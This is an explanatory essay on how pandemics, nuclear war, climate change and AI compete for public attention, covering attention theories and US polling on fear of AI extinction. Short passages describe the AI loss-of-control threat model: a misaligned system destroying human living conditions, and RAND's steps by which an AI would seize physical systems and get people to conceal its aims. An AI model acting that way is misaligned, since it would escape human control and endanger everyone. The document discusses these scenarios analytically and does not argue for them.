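# Public attention to existential risks: how pandemics, climate change and AI compete for it, and whether AI extinction risk is overstated

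## Existential risk, and the difference between concern, attention and priority

Existential risks are dangers that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. Researchers usually include nuclear war, severe pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Public interest in these dangers rises and falls. Fear of nuclear war ran high in the early 1980s, climate protesters filled city streets in 2019, a pandemic dominated the news in 2020, and since 2023 prominent scientists and company heads have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Critics say the AI warnings are overstated, which can mean that they distract from more pressing problems, that the danger is smaller than claimed, or that experts have raised false alarms before. The same critic often means all three, although different evidence bears on each.

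### What counts as an existential risk

The term "existential risk" took its present meaning in 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, applied it to dangers that would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His definition excludes disasters from which humanity could recover, however horrible. He called these endurable, and they would include a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade.

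Extinction risk is narrower than existential risk because it covers only outcomes in which no humans survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several examples of existential catastrophes in which people do survive. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. An oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme warming might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can feed. Greaves also points out that any definition that depends on permanence is awkward to apply, because someone living through such a takeover could not know that it was an existential catastrophe while the regime might still fall.

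A global catastrophe is less severe than either of these and more loosely defined, and researchers have not agreed on a threshold for it. In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions one proposal that sets the threshold at ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, which is well above the first threshold but below the second, and it came nowhere near causing human extinction.

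### How far each danger could go

The four dangers are physically very different, but they are grouped together because each could do harm on a scale that makes recovery doubtful. Governments have begun to treat them together too. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act called for a single assessment of AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and the research organisation RAND (2024) carried it out.

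How close any of the four comes to causing extinction is a separate question, which ÓhÉigeartaigh's review helps answer. So does a small exercise that the physical scientist Michael Vermeer describes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or the climate, leaving aside whether it would ever want to. Their answers are relevant to those three dangers as well as to AI.

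Pandemics are listed as an existential risk because disease has already killed on an enormous scale. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed perhaps 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone, since the disease would have to reach nearly every human community and kill or sterilise almost everyone there. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Engineered pathogens are harder to dismiss. The RAND team thought a combination of them could probably reach almost 100% lethality, which would leave isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction. There is little evidence to go on, and published judgements of this risk range from "extremely low" to the philosopher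 Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the coming century.

The worst fear about nuclear war is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail. One group of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States would kill more than five billion people, while another expects much less soot and a milder outcome. Billions would survive even under the higher estimate. ÓhÉigeartaigh and the RAND team both think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though a world in that condition would be badly placed to deal with anything else.

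Climate change already brings drought, flooding and heat, and at high temperatures it could cause famine across whole regions. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill think it is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. The climate researcher Luke Kemp and colleagues object that scientists have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored", and that warming could make other threats worse. Vermeer and colleagues concluded that people could survive ordinary warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. Making the whole planet uninhabitable would require someone to manufacture a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide and hide the work from international monitors. The case for calling climate change existential therefore rests mostly on lasting damage short of extinction and on its combined effects with other dangers.

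Unlike the other risks, AI has no historical record of mass death to extrapolate from. People could use it to fight more destructive wars or to design pathogens, but the scenario with the most direct link to extinction is loss of control, in which developers build a system that plans better than any human and has goals that do not match theirs. The system then destroys the conditions for human life because nothing in its goals gives it a reason to preserve them. Researchers disagree sharply about how likely this is. Many signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while others of equal standing consider it remote. Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but concluded that extinction was possible, though very hard to bring about. In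 their analysis, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing, and then keep going after society had collapsed. The first requirement is open to challenge, because in the loss-of-control scenario humans die as a side effect of some other aim.

The ranking of the four dangers depends on the measure used. Infectious disease ranks first and AI last by deaths so far, but AI and engineered pathogens rank above nuclear war and warming by the chance that nobody survives, at least on these two accounts. Two people can expect the same effects from warming and still disagree about whether climate change is "existential".

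### Concern, attention and priority

People also speak loosely about how seriously the public takes a danger. *Concern* is how worried people say they are when asked about a danger. *Attention* is how much people read, search, post or report about it in a given period. *Priority* is where people rank it against other problems when they have to choose.

Two polls from the autumn of 2026 show that many people can be concerned about a risk that few consider the top priority. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the September figures of Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a long-running series in which Americans name the country's most important problem in their own words, about 1% gave an answer related to advancing computers or technology.

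The two results are compatible. Quinnipiac's interviewers asked people how they felt about the danger, whereas Gallup's respondents had to think of it unprompted and choose it from among all national problems. They also had to consider it a problem for the country today, and someone who expects AI to threaten human survival in twenty years can still name the cost of living now.

Part of the gap between concern and priority would appear for any problem. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans called inflation a very big problem for the country in April 2026. In the same month, only 11% of Gallup's respondents named inflation or the cost of living as the most important problem. That gap doesn't imply that Americans were insincere about prices. But the drop is proportionally much steeper for AI. Quinnipiac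 found that 38% were very concerned that AI could end humanity, even without counting those who were less concerned, while only about 1% named any technology issue as the most important problem, and most of those answers may have had nothing to do with extinction.

Neither poll measured attention, which researchers gauge by counting newspaper articles, internet searches or social media posts. These counts need not match the poll results. An investor may read about AI every morning without anxiety, while someone who has dreaded nuclear war for forty years may seldom read about it.

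The distinction matters most when the question is whether dangers compete. In a ranking, they must. If a war moves to the top of the list, something else moves down, even if nobody worries about it any less. Attention is also limited, because newspapers have limited space and readers have limited time. A question about concern imposes no such limit. In the Pew survey, large majorities called inflation, the affordability of health care and the role of money in politics very big problems, and respondents could report one worry without giving up another. A fall in the priority of climate change is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that people have stopped worrying about it.

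### Three claims behind one complaint

The complaint that AI extinction is overplayed usually contains some mixture of these claims:

1. Warnings of AI extinction take attention from other problems.
2. The risk of extinction from AI is overstated.
3. Past alarms about catastrophe were mostly false.

Whether warnings about AI extinction take attention from other problems is a question about audiences. Researchers might survey the same people repeatedly while a new danger fills the news, show a warning to a random half of a sample and then ask everyone about climate change, or compare how much newspapers cover other problems before and after the warnings. Even an excellent study of this kind can leave the probability of extinction as uncertain as before.

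Whether the risk is overstated depends on what AI systems can do, what they will be able to do, and how well people can control them. The relevant evidence includes observations of existing systems, arguments about how a catastrophe would unfold (such as the RAND exercise), and the estimates of experts and forecasters. Calling the risk overstated also requires saying which estimate is too high. Vermeer reports that forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. If the true figure were 1%, the top of that range would be ten times too high. An overstated risk can still be serious, since a 1% chance of losing eight billion people is equivalent, in expectation, to 80 million deaths.

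The claim about past alarms is a matter for historians, who have to establish what the warners predicted in each case, what governments and companies did in response, and what happened. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that was not real or was far smaller than stated. The predicted disaster also fails to arrive when people avert a real danger after a warning, but that warning was not a false alarm.

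Any one of these claims could be true and the others false. If warnings about AI are about right and most earlier alarms were sound, news about extinction could still push climate change off the front page, because accurate news takes up as much space as inaccurate news. If extinction from AI is a hundred times less likely than the people warning about it believe, their warnings might still do other causes no harm, provided that people who hear them go on caring about everything else as before. Most earlier alarms might also have been sound. Finally, if most past alarms were false, the present one could still be accurate, since earlier mistakes don't make a new danger unreal, and it might draw no attention from anything else.

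The claims are still related. A poor record of past alarms gives some reason to discount a new one, though how much is disputable. Anyone who believes the risk from AI is close to zero will resent whatever attention it gets, while someone who believes it is 10% may think the loss to other causes is justified. People's views on the size of the risk therefore affect their views on distraction, which may be why the claims are so often made together.

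"Overplayed" can mean either that a danger gets too much coverage or that people assign it too high a probability. Forecasts, technical findings and arguments about mechanisms are the evidence on probability, as they are on whether the risk is overstated. Judging coverage requires counts of articles, posts and speeches, and a standard for how much coverage a danger deserves. The standard is harder to establish than the counts because it has to weigh how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and whether public discussion helps to prevent it. People who agree on the counts may still disagree about the standard.

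A low probability does not settle how much attention a risk should get. Greaves sets out an argument common among those who study existential risk, that even a tiny reduction in the probability of catastrophe could be worth a great deal because so much is at stake. On that view, a danger with one chance in a thousand might deserve more coverage than it gets. A correctly stated high probability can also get more coverage than it deserves if the press repeats it daily to readers who can do nothing about it. Gallup's 1% is some evidence that AI has not taken over the public's priorities, but it has no bearing on whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 0.01%.

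Vermeer's position shows how the two senses differ, since a person can call confident predictions of doom overplayed and still want more work on the problem. Vermeer thinks extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about, doubts that forecasters' percentages are much use to policymakers, and rejects a halt to AI development because people value its benefits. Yet Vermeer favours investment in AI safety research, arguing that the same precautions would reduce lesser but more certain harms.

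## Theories of why public attention to a danger rises and falls

Public attention to a danger can change much faster than the danger does. Around 1970 Americans became urgently concerned about pollution, although the air and water had not suddenly worsened, and within a decade few named it as one of the country's biggest problems. Social scientists have variously attributed such swings to people tiring of a problem, problems competing for limited space, alarm spreading from person to person, and limits on how much one person can worry about. These explanations differ on what happens to attention to older dangers when a new one appears, so they bear on the complaint that AI takes attention from other risks.

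### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs proposed the best-known explanation in his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) largely reprints. He argued that many American domestic problems pass through five stages, almost always in the same order but at different speeds.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but few other people notice it. Downs thought conditions were usually worse before the public noticed them than after, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition as examples. The next stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, often follows a dramatic event, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967. People are frightened but confident that society can solve the problem soon if it tries hard enough.

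In the third stage, the public realises that solving the problem would take money and also sacrifices by large groups, because the arrangements that cause the problem usually benefit someone. For example, cars cause smog and congestion, but millions of people keep buying them. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. By this time another problem has usually reached the stage of alarmed discovery, and it attracts more public attention because it is newer.

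Downs called the last stage a "prolonged limbo", in which interest revives only now and then. But the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm tend to outlast it, so Downs expected a problem that had been through the cycle to receive more attention, on average, than one the public had never discovered.

In Downs's theory, cost and boredom are already reducing interest in the old problem when a new danger arrives and speeds up the decline. If climate change left the front pages just as AI reached them, the theory would give no reason to assume that AI had started the decline.

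Downs did not think that every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do tend to meet three conditions:

1. Most people do not suffer from the problem. Downs had in mind problems that usually affect less than 15% of the population.
2. The arrangements that cause the suffering bring large benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority.
3. The problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or has lost them.

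Excitement helps a danger hold public attention because much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment" (Downs, quoted in Simonpoli 2023). When television stopped showing riots every night, interest in their causes dropped sharply.

Downs expected concern about the environment to follow the same course but to last longer than most. He reasoned that pollution was visible and threatened almost everyone, that the public could blame a small number of companies for it, and that technology could remove much of it without people having to live differently.

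Existential risks fit Downs's conditions unevenly. A severe pandemic fails the first, that most people are not suffering from the problem, because it sickens or confines a large part of the population. Extinction by AI or nuclear war meets it fully, because nobody has yet suffered it, so public interest depends on anticipation. By Downs's reasoning, attention to those two risks should fade quickly between dramatic events. It would count against the theory if a costly, unsolved problem that met all three conditions stayed at the centre of public attention for many years, or if attention regularly fell only after the problem had eased.

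### Testing the cycle on government

Downs relied on impressions rather than counts. Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in the structure of the US federal government (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985). They used the official government manual to list every federal organisation that was created, replaced another or closed between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted these 2,071 events by policy area and decade. Such changes usually require a law or a formal order, so they indicate that politicians were paying attention. Budgets are a poorer sign because they can grow just because more people qualify for a benefit.

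Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. Agriculture and public works peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, and health and energy in the 1970s. The environment had the most concentrated peak, with 22 of its 33 events between 1970 and mid-1982 and the rest in the 1960s.

Peters and Hogwood also found support for Downs's claim that a problem gets more attention after its peak than it did before. In the areas they compared, activity was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it. But the pattern was weak in some areas. Transport bodies, for example, changed about 20 times in each decade before the 1960s peak and 22 times in the twelve and a half years after it, which is a slightly lower annual rate.

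The study corrects Downs on several points. In defence, only 100 of the 250 events of the 1940s were the founding of new organisations, whereas nearly all should have been if the peak were simply a burst of enthusiasm. Most new bodies were soon reorganised. In commerce, 76% of the events of the 1940s replaced existing organisations, against 38% in the 1930s. Governments kept returning to the problem to repair or extend what they had built in a hurry.

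Downs also left unclear whether the public realises the cost before or after the government acts. Peters and Hogwood point out that the order makes a great difference, because an agency that already exists when enthusiasm fades has staff and clients with good reasons to defend it. Finally, they treat wars and energy crises as a separate class, because outside events sustain attention to them, as they did in the Second World War. A pandemic presumably belongs in the same class for as long as people are dying.

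Peters and Hogwood compared the peaks in reorganisation with 79 Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, public interest and reorganisation peaked in the same decade. In four others, reorganisation peaked a decade later, and in social welfare it peaked before public interest did. That fits the idea that governments respond to public attention. Decades are a coarse measure, though, because Downs was describing interest that could come and go in a few years. The study is good evidence of long waves of federal government activity but only indirect evidence of a cycle in public attention.

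### Issues that persist or come back

One objection to Downs is that some issues never fade. Guber and Bosso (2012) observed in *Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse* that the economy persistently tops polls on the most important problem, while the environment does so only briefly after a striking event. Downs's defenders can reply that the economy affects most people and so falls outside the theory, although Downs himself listed unemployment among the problems that only a minority suffers from. The reply is fair, but analysts have to apply the theory's conditions in advance. If they decide afterwards which problems met the conditions, no lasting issue can ever count against the theory.

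The environment is a harder case because attention to it did fade but then came back. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed polls from the 1970s and found that few people still named pollution among the biggest problems, although support for environmental protection had held up. Anagnostopoulos reported in the *Harvard Crimson* that by 1990 a substantial number of Americans were naming the environment as their first concern. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote in 1995 that she had watched the environment go through the full cycle twice, and that the first wave of publicity had lasted almost a decade. A year later, Resources for the Future described commitment to a healthy environment as nearly universal among Americans, even though most had turned their attention elsewhere.

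Downs allowed for revivals and for a higher average level of attention, so this history does not refute him, though it does suggest that "limbo" was a poor name for the final stage. Breeman and Timmermans (2017), in *Dynamics in Attention to Environmental Problems*, conclude from earlier American research that public interest peaked and fell much as Downs predicted, while political attention lasted because permanent institutions now had the job of dealing with the problem. For their own study, they coded the annual government speeches of Denmark, the Netherlands, Britain and Spain, along with the conclusions of European Union summits. National attention to the environment fell as the subject became increasingly a European one, so the national speeches alone could give the false impression that interest had declined.

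### Competition for limited space

Downs attributed shifts in public attention mainly to boredom and cost, while the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk attributed them mainly to competition. Their paper *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in "public arenas" such as newspapers, television, legislatures, courts and charitable foundations. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, so it can take up only a few problems at once. Private citizens also have limited time and sympathy. Unless capacity grows, one problem can gain attention only if others lose it.

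Seriousness is only one of the things that determine which problems get attention. Editors and politicians favour drama and novelty, and interest in a subject fades when it is constantly repeated. A problem also does better if it touches on widely shared cultural worries, suits powerful political interests, and fits an institution's schedule, for instance when news arrives before a deadline or a bill is ready before an election. Advocates learn these preferences and keep redescribing their problem so that it seems dramatic again. Success in one arena helps in others, because reporters cover hearings and legislators read the papers.

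A few problems get a lot of public attention, and most get almost none. Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, say that communities of professionals, activists and interest groups sustain attention to a larger number of problems in between. That would explain how a danger can occupy specialists for decades while the wider public hardly thinks about it.

In this model, unlike in Downs's, a new danger that gains a place in a crowded arena directly displaces something else. The model doesn't predict what will be displaced. Articles on AI extinction might replace articles on climate change, but they might just as easily replace articles on smartphones. The model would look wrong if coverage of a new danger grew greatly in an arena of fixed size and coverage of everything else held steady. This is harder to test online, where space for articles isn't fixed, although readers' time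 is still limited.

Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, examined what drives these rises and falls in practice. They combined Downs's cycle with competition between issues, and added the influence of where officials make decisions and how advocates and journalists frame the subject. Regulatory agencies admit few participants and discuss matters in technical terms, which produces little news. When a dispute moves to Congress or the White House, more groups join in, the language becomes moral and dramatic, and political reporters take over from science and business reporters. Coverage grows because newspapers employ more political reporters and give them more space.

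Nisbet and Huge applied the model to about 25 years of articles on genetically modified crops in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, through 2004. The most dramatic episode began in September 2000, when campaigners found StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had approved only as animal feed, in taco shells. Food companies recalled millions of boxes of products. Coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record but was still small compared with coverage of other science and food stories. Public concern stayed low and regulation changed little.

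Bad timing for the campaigners was part of the explanation, since their story had to compete with a close presidential election and the disputed count in Florida, as the public arenas model predicts. But decisions about modified crops had also stayed in the regulatory agencies for years, and business and science reporters covered most of the StarLink affair. Either cause could have kept the story small, and one episode isn't enough to show which did. Earlier coverage had also been light, when there was no disputed election, so the institutional explanation probably matters more. For other dangers too, a record level of attention may still be low, and a frightening event does not guarantee widespread public alarm.

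### Availability cascades

Competition explains why a problem loses public attention better than it explains how fear can spread through a country within months. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explain that spread in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They start from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people judge an event to be more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Public discussion supplies examples, so talking about a danger makes it seem more likely, which leads people to talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade.

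Two mechanisms drive an availability cascade. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt the apparent beliefs of others, who may know just as little. Following others can be rational for each person who lacks better information, even if everyone ends up mistaken. In a reputational cascade, people repeat the common view, or keep quiet about their doubts, because they want approval and fear blame. Some activists, officials, journalists and companies understand the process and try to set it off. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs and say their motives may be selfish, altruistic or mixed.

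Their longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a disused canal where a chemical company had put more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain. Tests found carcinogens in nearby basements, at low levels that the federal Environmental Protection Agency did not consider threatening. In 1978 a resident named Lois Gibbs read alarming reports in the local paper, took a petition from door to door and became the homeowners' leader. In the informational part of the process, news of the residents' meetings spread by word of mouth and neighbours compared the air readings from their homes. The reputational part followed, as people who questioned the health data risked being accused of joining a cover-up.

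New York's health commissioner declared an emergency in August 1978, and President Carter did the same within days. In early 1980 a panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had no noticeable effect. In May the *New York Times* reported on its front page a study that found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists later discredited the study. After the report, Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which committed $1.6 billion over five years to cleaning up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 the total had reached $13.6 billion.

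Kuran and Sunstein judged in 1999, from the health studies then available, that nobody had proved the site to be a significant risk to anyone. They chose their cases to illustrate costly mistakes, so the cases cannot show how often cascades form around serious dangers and how often around trivial ones. They admit in a footnote that a vivid story persuades readers through the same mental shortcut they describe.

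Calling a public alarm a cascade doesn't show that it is false. Kuran and Sunstein say that campaigns of this kind often do good by forcing debate on neglected problems, and they give the struggle for black civil rights as an example of a cascade. A critic who shows that fear of AI spread through headlines and imitation has explained how people came to believe AI is dangerous, but still has to show that the belief is wrong.

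According to the theory, concern about a new danger should rise steeply after a memorable event and depend only loosely on the size of the risk. The rise should be steepest where people know little about the danger themselves, and some people should express more alarm in public than they feel in private. The theory would be less credible if concern closely followed the technical findings and fell promptly when they were reassuring, or if people's anonymous answers matched what they said openly. The theory is less useful for explaining why alarms end. Kuran and Sunstein think mistaken beliefs may last indefinitely, and Americans still ranked waste sites among their worst environmental problems long after Love Canal had left the news.

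### The finite pool of worry and the finite pool of attention

None of these theories requires a limit on how much people can worry. The idea of such a limit goes back to the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who found in 1991 that people generally preferred to have two bad events on different days. They proposed that people have limited resources for coping with losses, which each loss depletes and time restores.

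That work was about misfortunes in a person's own life, and more about coping with them than fearing them. Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies decisions about climate risk, extended the idea to worry about dangers in general. In 2006 she argued that people have a finite pool of worry, so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. Her evidence included farmers in Argentina whose worry about politics fell as their worry about the climate rose, although the political risks had not changed. Extending the idea from coping to worrying is plausible but uncertain, because someone who could not bear two disasters in a week may still dread both.

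The hypothesis may explain only part of the change in American opinion on global warming. Guber and Bosso (2012), in *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment*, report that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about it fell by 13 percentage points in three years, to 28% in March 2010, during a severe recession. Worry about jobs may have displaced worry about warming. But Americans also became less likely to believe that human activity was the main cause of warming and more likely to think that the news exaggerated it. Worrying more about jobs would not by itself change anyone's opinion of the science. Guber and Bosso also mention partisan conflict and a controversy over climate scientists' leaked emails, either of which could have changed it.

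In a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, Weber and colleagues distinguished the finite pool of attention from the finite pool of worry. Under the attention hypothesis, time spent reading, searching or talking about one danger leaves less time for others, whether or not worry about them changes. Some trade-off is hard to avoid because time is more obviously limited than worry, but people can also make room for a new danger by giving up sport or celebrity gossip.

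When a new danger arrives, the pool of attention hypothesis predicts less attention to old dangers, and the pool of worry hypothesis predicts less worry about them. Falling searches and news coverage of the old dangers would support the first, but testing the second requires surveying the same people repeatedly. Comparing different people at one time can mislead, because anxious people tend to worry more about everything and might have larger, but still finite, pools of worry.

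The hypothesis about worry also does not specify how large the pool is. If most people could worry more than they do, a new danger can add to their total worry without reducing their worry about other dangers, and a defender can explain any failed test by saying the pool was not yet full. The fairest test is therefore a danger large and frightening enough that it should fill anyone's pool, which is why researchers turned to COVID-19.

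## Opinion polls on fear of AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war

Opinion polls are the largest body of evidence on how much people worry about each danger. Pollsters can track concern across a whole country and compare one danger with another. But they usually question a new sample each time, so they cannot tell whether someone who started to worry about AI stopped worrying about climate change. The results also depend heavily on the question. In surveys since 2023, the share of people who counted AI among the threats to humanity ranged from 9% to 73%, and much of that range comes from differences in the questions.

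### Concern that AI will end the human race

The most useful series began on April 3, 2023, when the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

Just before that question, the poll had quoted a warning about "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed people. After comments on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll a few days later without the quotation. It began with a question about the chance of human extinction from any cause, listed AI as one of nine possible causes, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, as 10% did. The total was 46% again, so the quotation had probably not inflated the first result.

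Concern had fallen slightly when YouGov (2023) asked again that November, and it was lower still by the end of 2024, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) found it rising again, and YouGov (2026) found it almost back to its original level.

| Date of poll | People questioned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
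| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November 27 – December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March 31 – April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

A sample of about 1,100 has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, and the margin on the difference between two such samples is closer to 6. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 10-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 or the 9-point recovery by the spring of 2026, but changes of two or three points could easily be due to chance. After three years of rapid progress in AI, concern was about the same as at the start. The share who were very concerned was 19% at the start and 18% in April 2026.

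The dip resembles what Downs predicted for a danger that nobody has yet suffered from, although he wrote about public interest and this question measures worry. The recovery is harder to connect to a single event, and much of it had happened by June 2025, more than a year before the warnings of September 2026.

Familiarity with AI does not seem to reduce concern. In the second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. These results fit poorly with an availability cascade, which should cause the most alarm among people who know least about a danger. Age may explain part of the pattern, because younger people were more concerned and probably use AI more. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared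 with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

### Liberals and conservatives

Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. Unless concern fell among moderates, the national total must have been higher in 2026 than in 2023.

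The size of the political gap varies with the question. In a September 18–21 poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question covered every kind of risk, including lost jobs. A poll for Politico the same month asked about AI destroying humanity, and 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate chance of it.

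Climate change divides Americans by party far more than nuclear war does. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Democrats and Republicans chose nuclear war at almost the same rate (56% and 55%), but 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

It is not clear why only liberals became more worried about AI. If alarming news had been enough, conservatives should have become more worried too. The pattern is also evidence against the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, since liberals already worried more about climate change and should have had less room for a new fear. This evidence is weak, though, because their worry about climate change might have fallen over the same three years.

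### Polls after the warnings of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and its chief executive called for slower development. The first poll was Politico's, of more than 2,000 adults. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were almost certain that it could, while 22% saw little or no risk. Only 26% thought AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt. The headline overstates the result, because the pollsters asked how likely people thought the danger was, and someone can see a moderate chance of disaster without being terrified.

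Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Such harm could be much less severe than extinction, so this result is only weak evidence about fear of extinction. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar rise in general worry.

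The Quinnipiac University Poll at the end of the month found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This was 28 points above the 45% that YouGov had found half a year earlier, in April, but the two polls asked different questions. YouGov asked whether AI *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it *could potentially* threaten human survival, which is easier to agree with. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it, while almost everyone in the Quinnipiac poll gave a definite reply. Leaving out the undecided in both polls raises YouGov's figure to about 54% and Quinnipiac's to about 74%.

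The different verbs probably explain much of the remaining 20 points. In October 2025, long before the warnings, YouGov used another wording in a survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo. Most thought that AI might one day destroy humanity, Android Central reported, but the figure in the regular series was well under half both before and after that survey.

Polls that repeat the same question give better evidence of change, and their results are mixed. Concern among liberals rose a great deal on YouGov's unchanged question, but over three years. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The warnings may have made people more afraid of an extreme outcome without changing their opinion of AI in general.

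All these polls took place within a few weeks of the warnings, so they cannot show whether the concern lasted. After the first wave of warnings in spring 2023, concern on the YouGov question fell 10 points in about twenty months.

### Where people rank these dangers

Widespread concern about AI has had almost no effect on what Americans call the country's most important problem. In Gallup's figures for October 2026, 1% gave an answer about technology, the same as in September. The environment also drew 1%, and disease less than 0.5%. In the spring of 2020, by contrast, the coronavirus became one of the most common answers within weeks.

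AI cannot be the main reason so few people named the environment. Even if everyone who named technology had named the environment instead, its figure would have been only 2%.

Economic worries are the more obvious competitor for public attention. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026), published in early October, reported that inflation had been the top issue for four years and had just grown in importance. The AI warnings a few weeks earlier had clearly not lowered its ranking. Shortly before the November midterm elections, Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and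 the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026).

Even voters who think AI will probably kill everyone rarely seem to rank it among their most important issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (The Argument, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of respondents, 27% considered it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without placing AI there.

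Subtraction leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a top issue. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but the difference is small. It also follows that most of the voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely, and presumably had jobs or some other harm in mind.

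The magazine headline's claim that the other 25% "don't care" goes too far, because voters who could name only two issues had to leave out any others. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued more carefully that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly. Jain compared this to the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, which damaged Republicans much more once it happened than earlier polls had indicated. The rise of the coronavirus in Gallup's list also fits this explanation.

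The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found a similar gap between how large people think a risk is and how much priority they give it. For *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2019), he had about 3,000 Americans compare 100 life-threatening risks in pairs. They were good at judging which risks killed more people (their judgements had a 0.82 correlation with actual mortality). But those judgements explained relatively little about which risks they wanted the government to reduce. Their views on whether the victims deserved protection and whether government should intervene in that part of life explained more.

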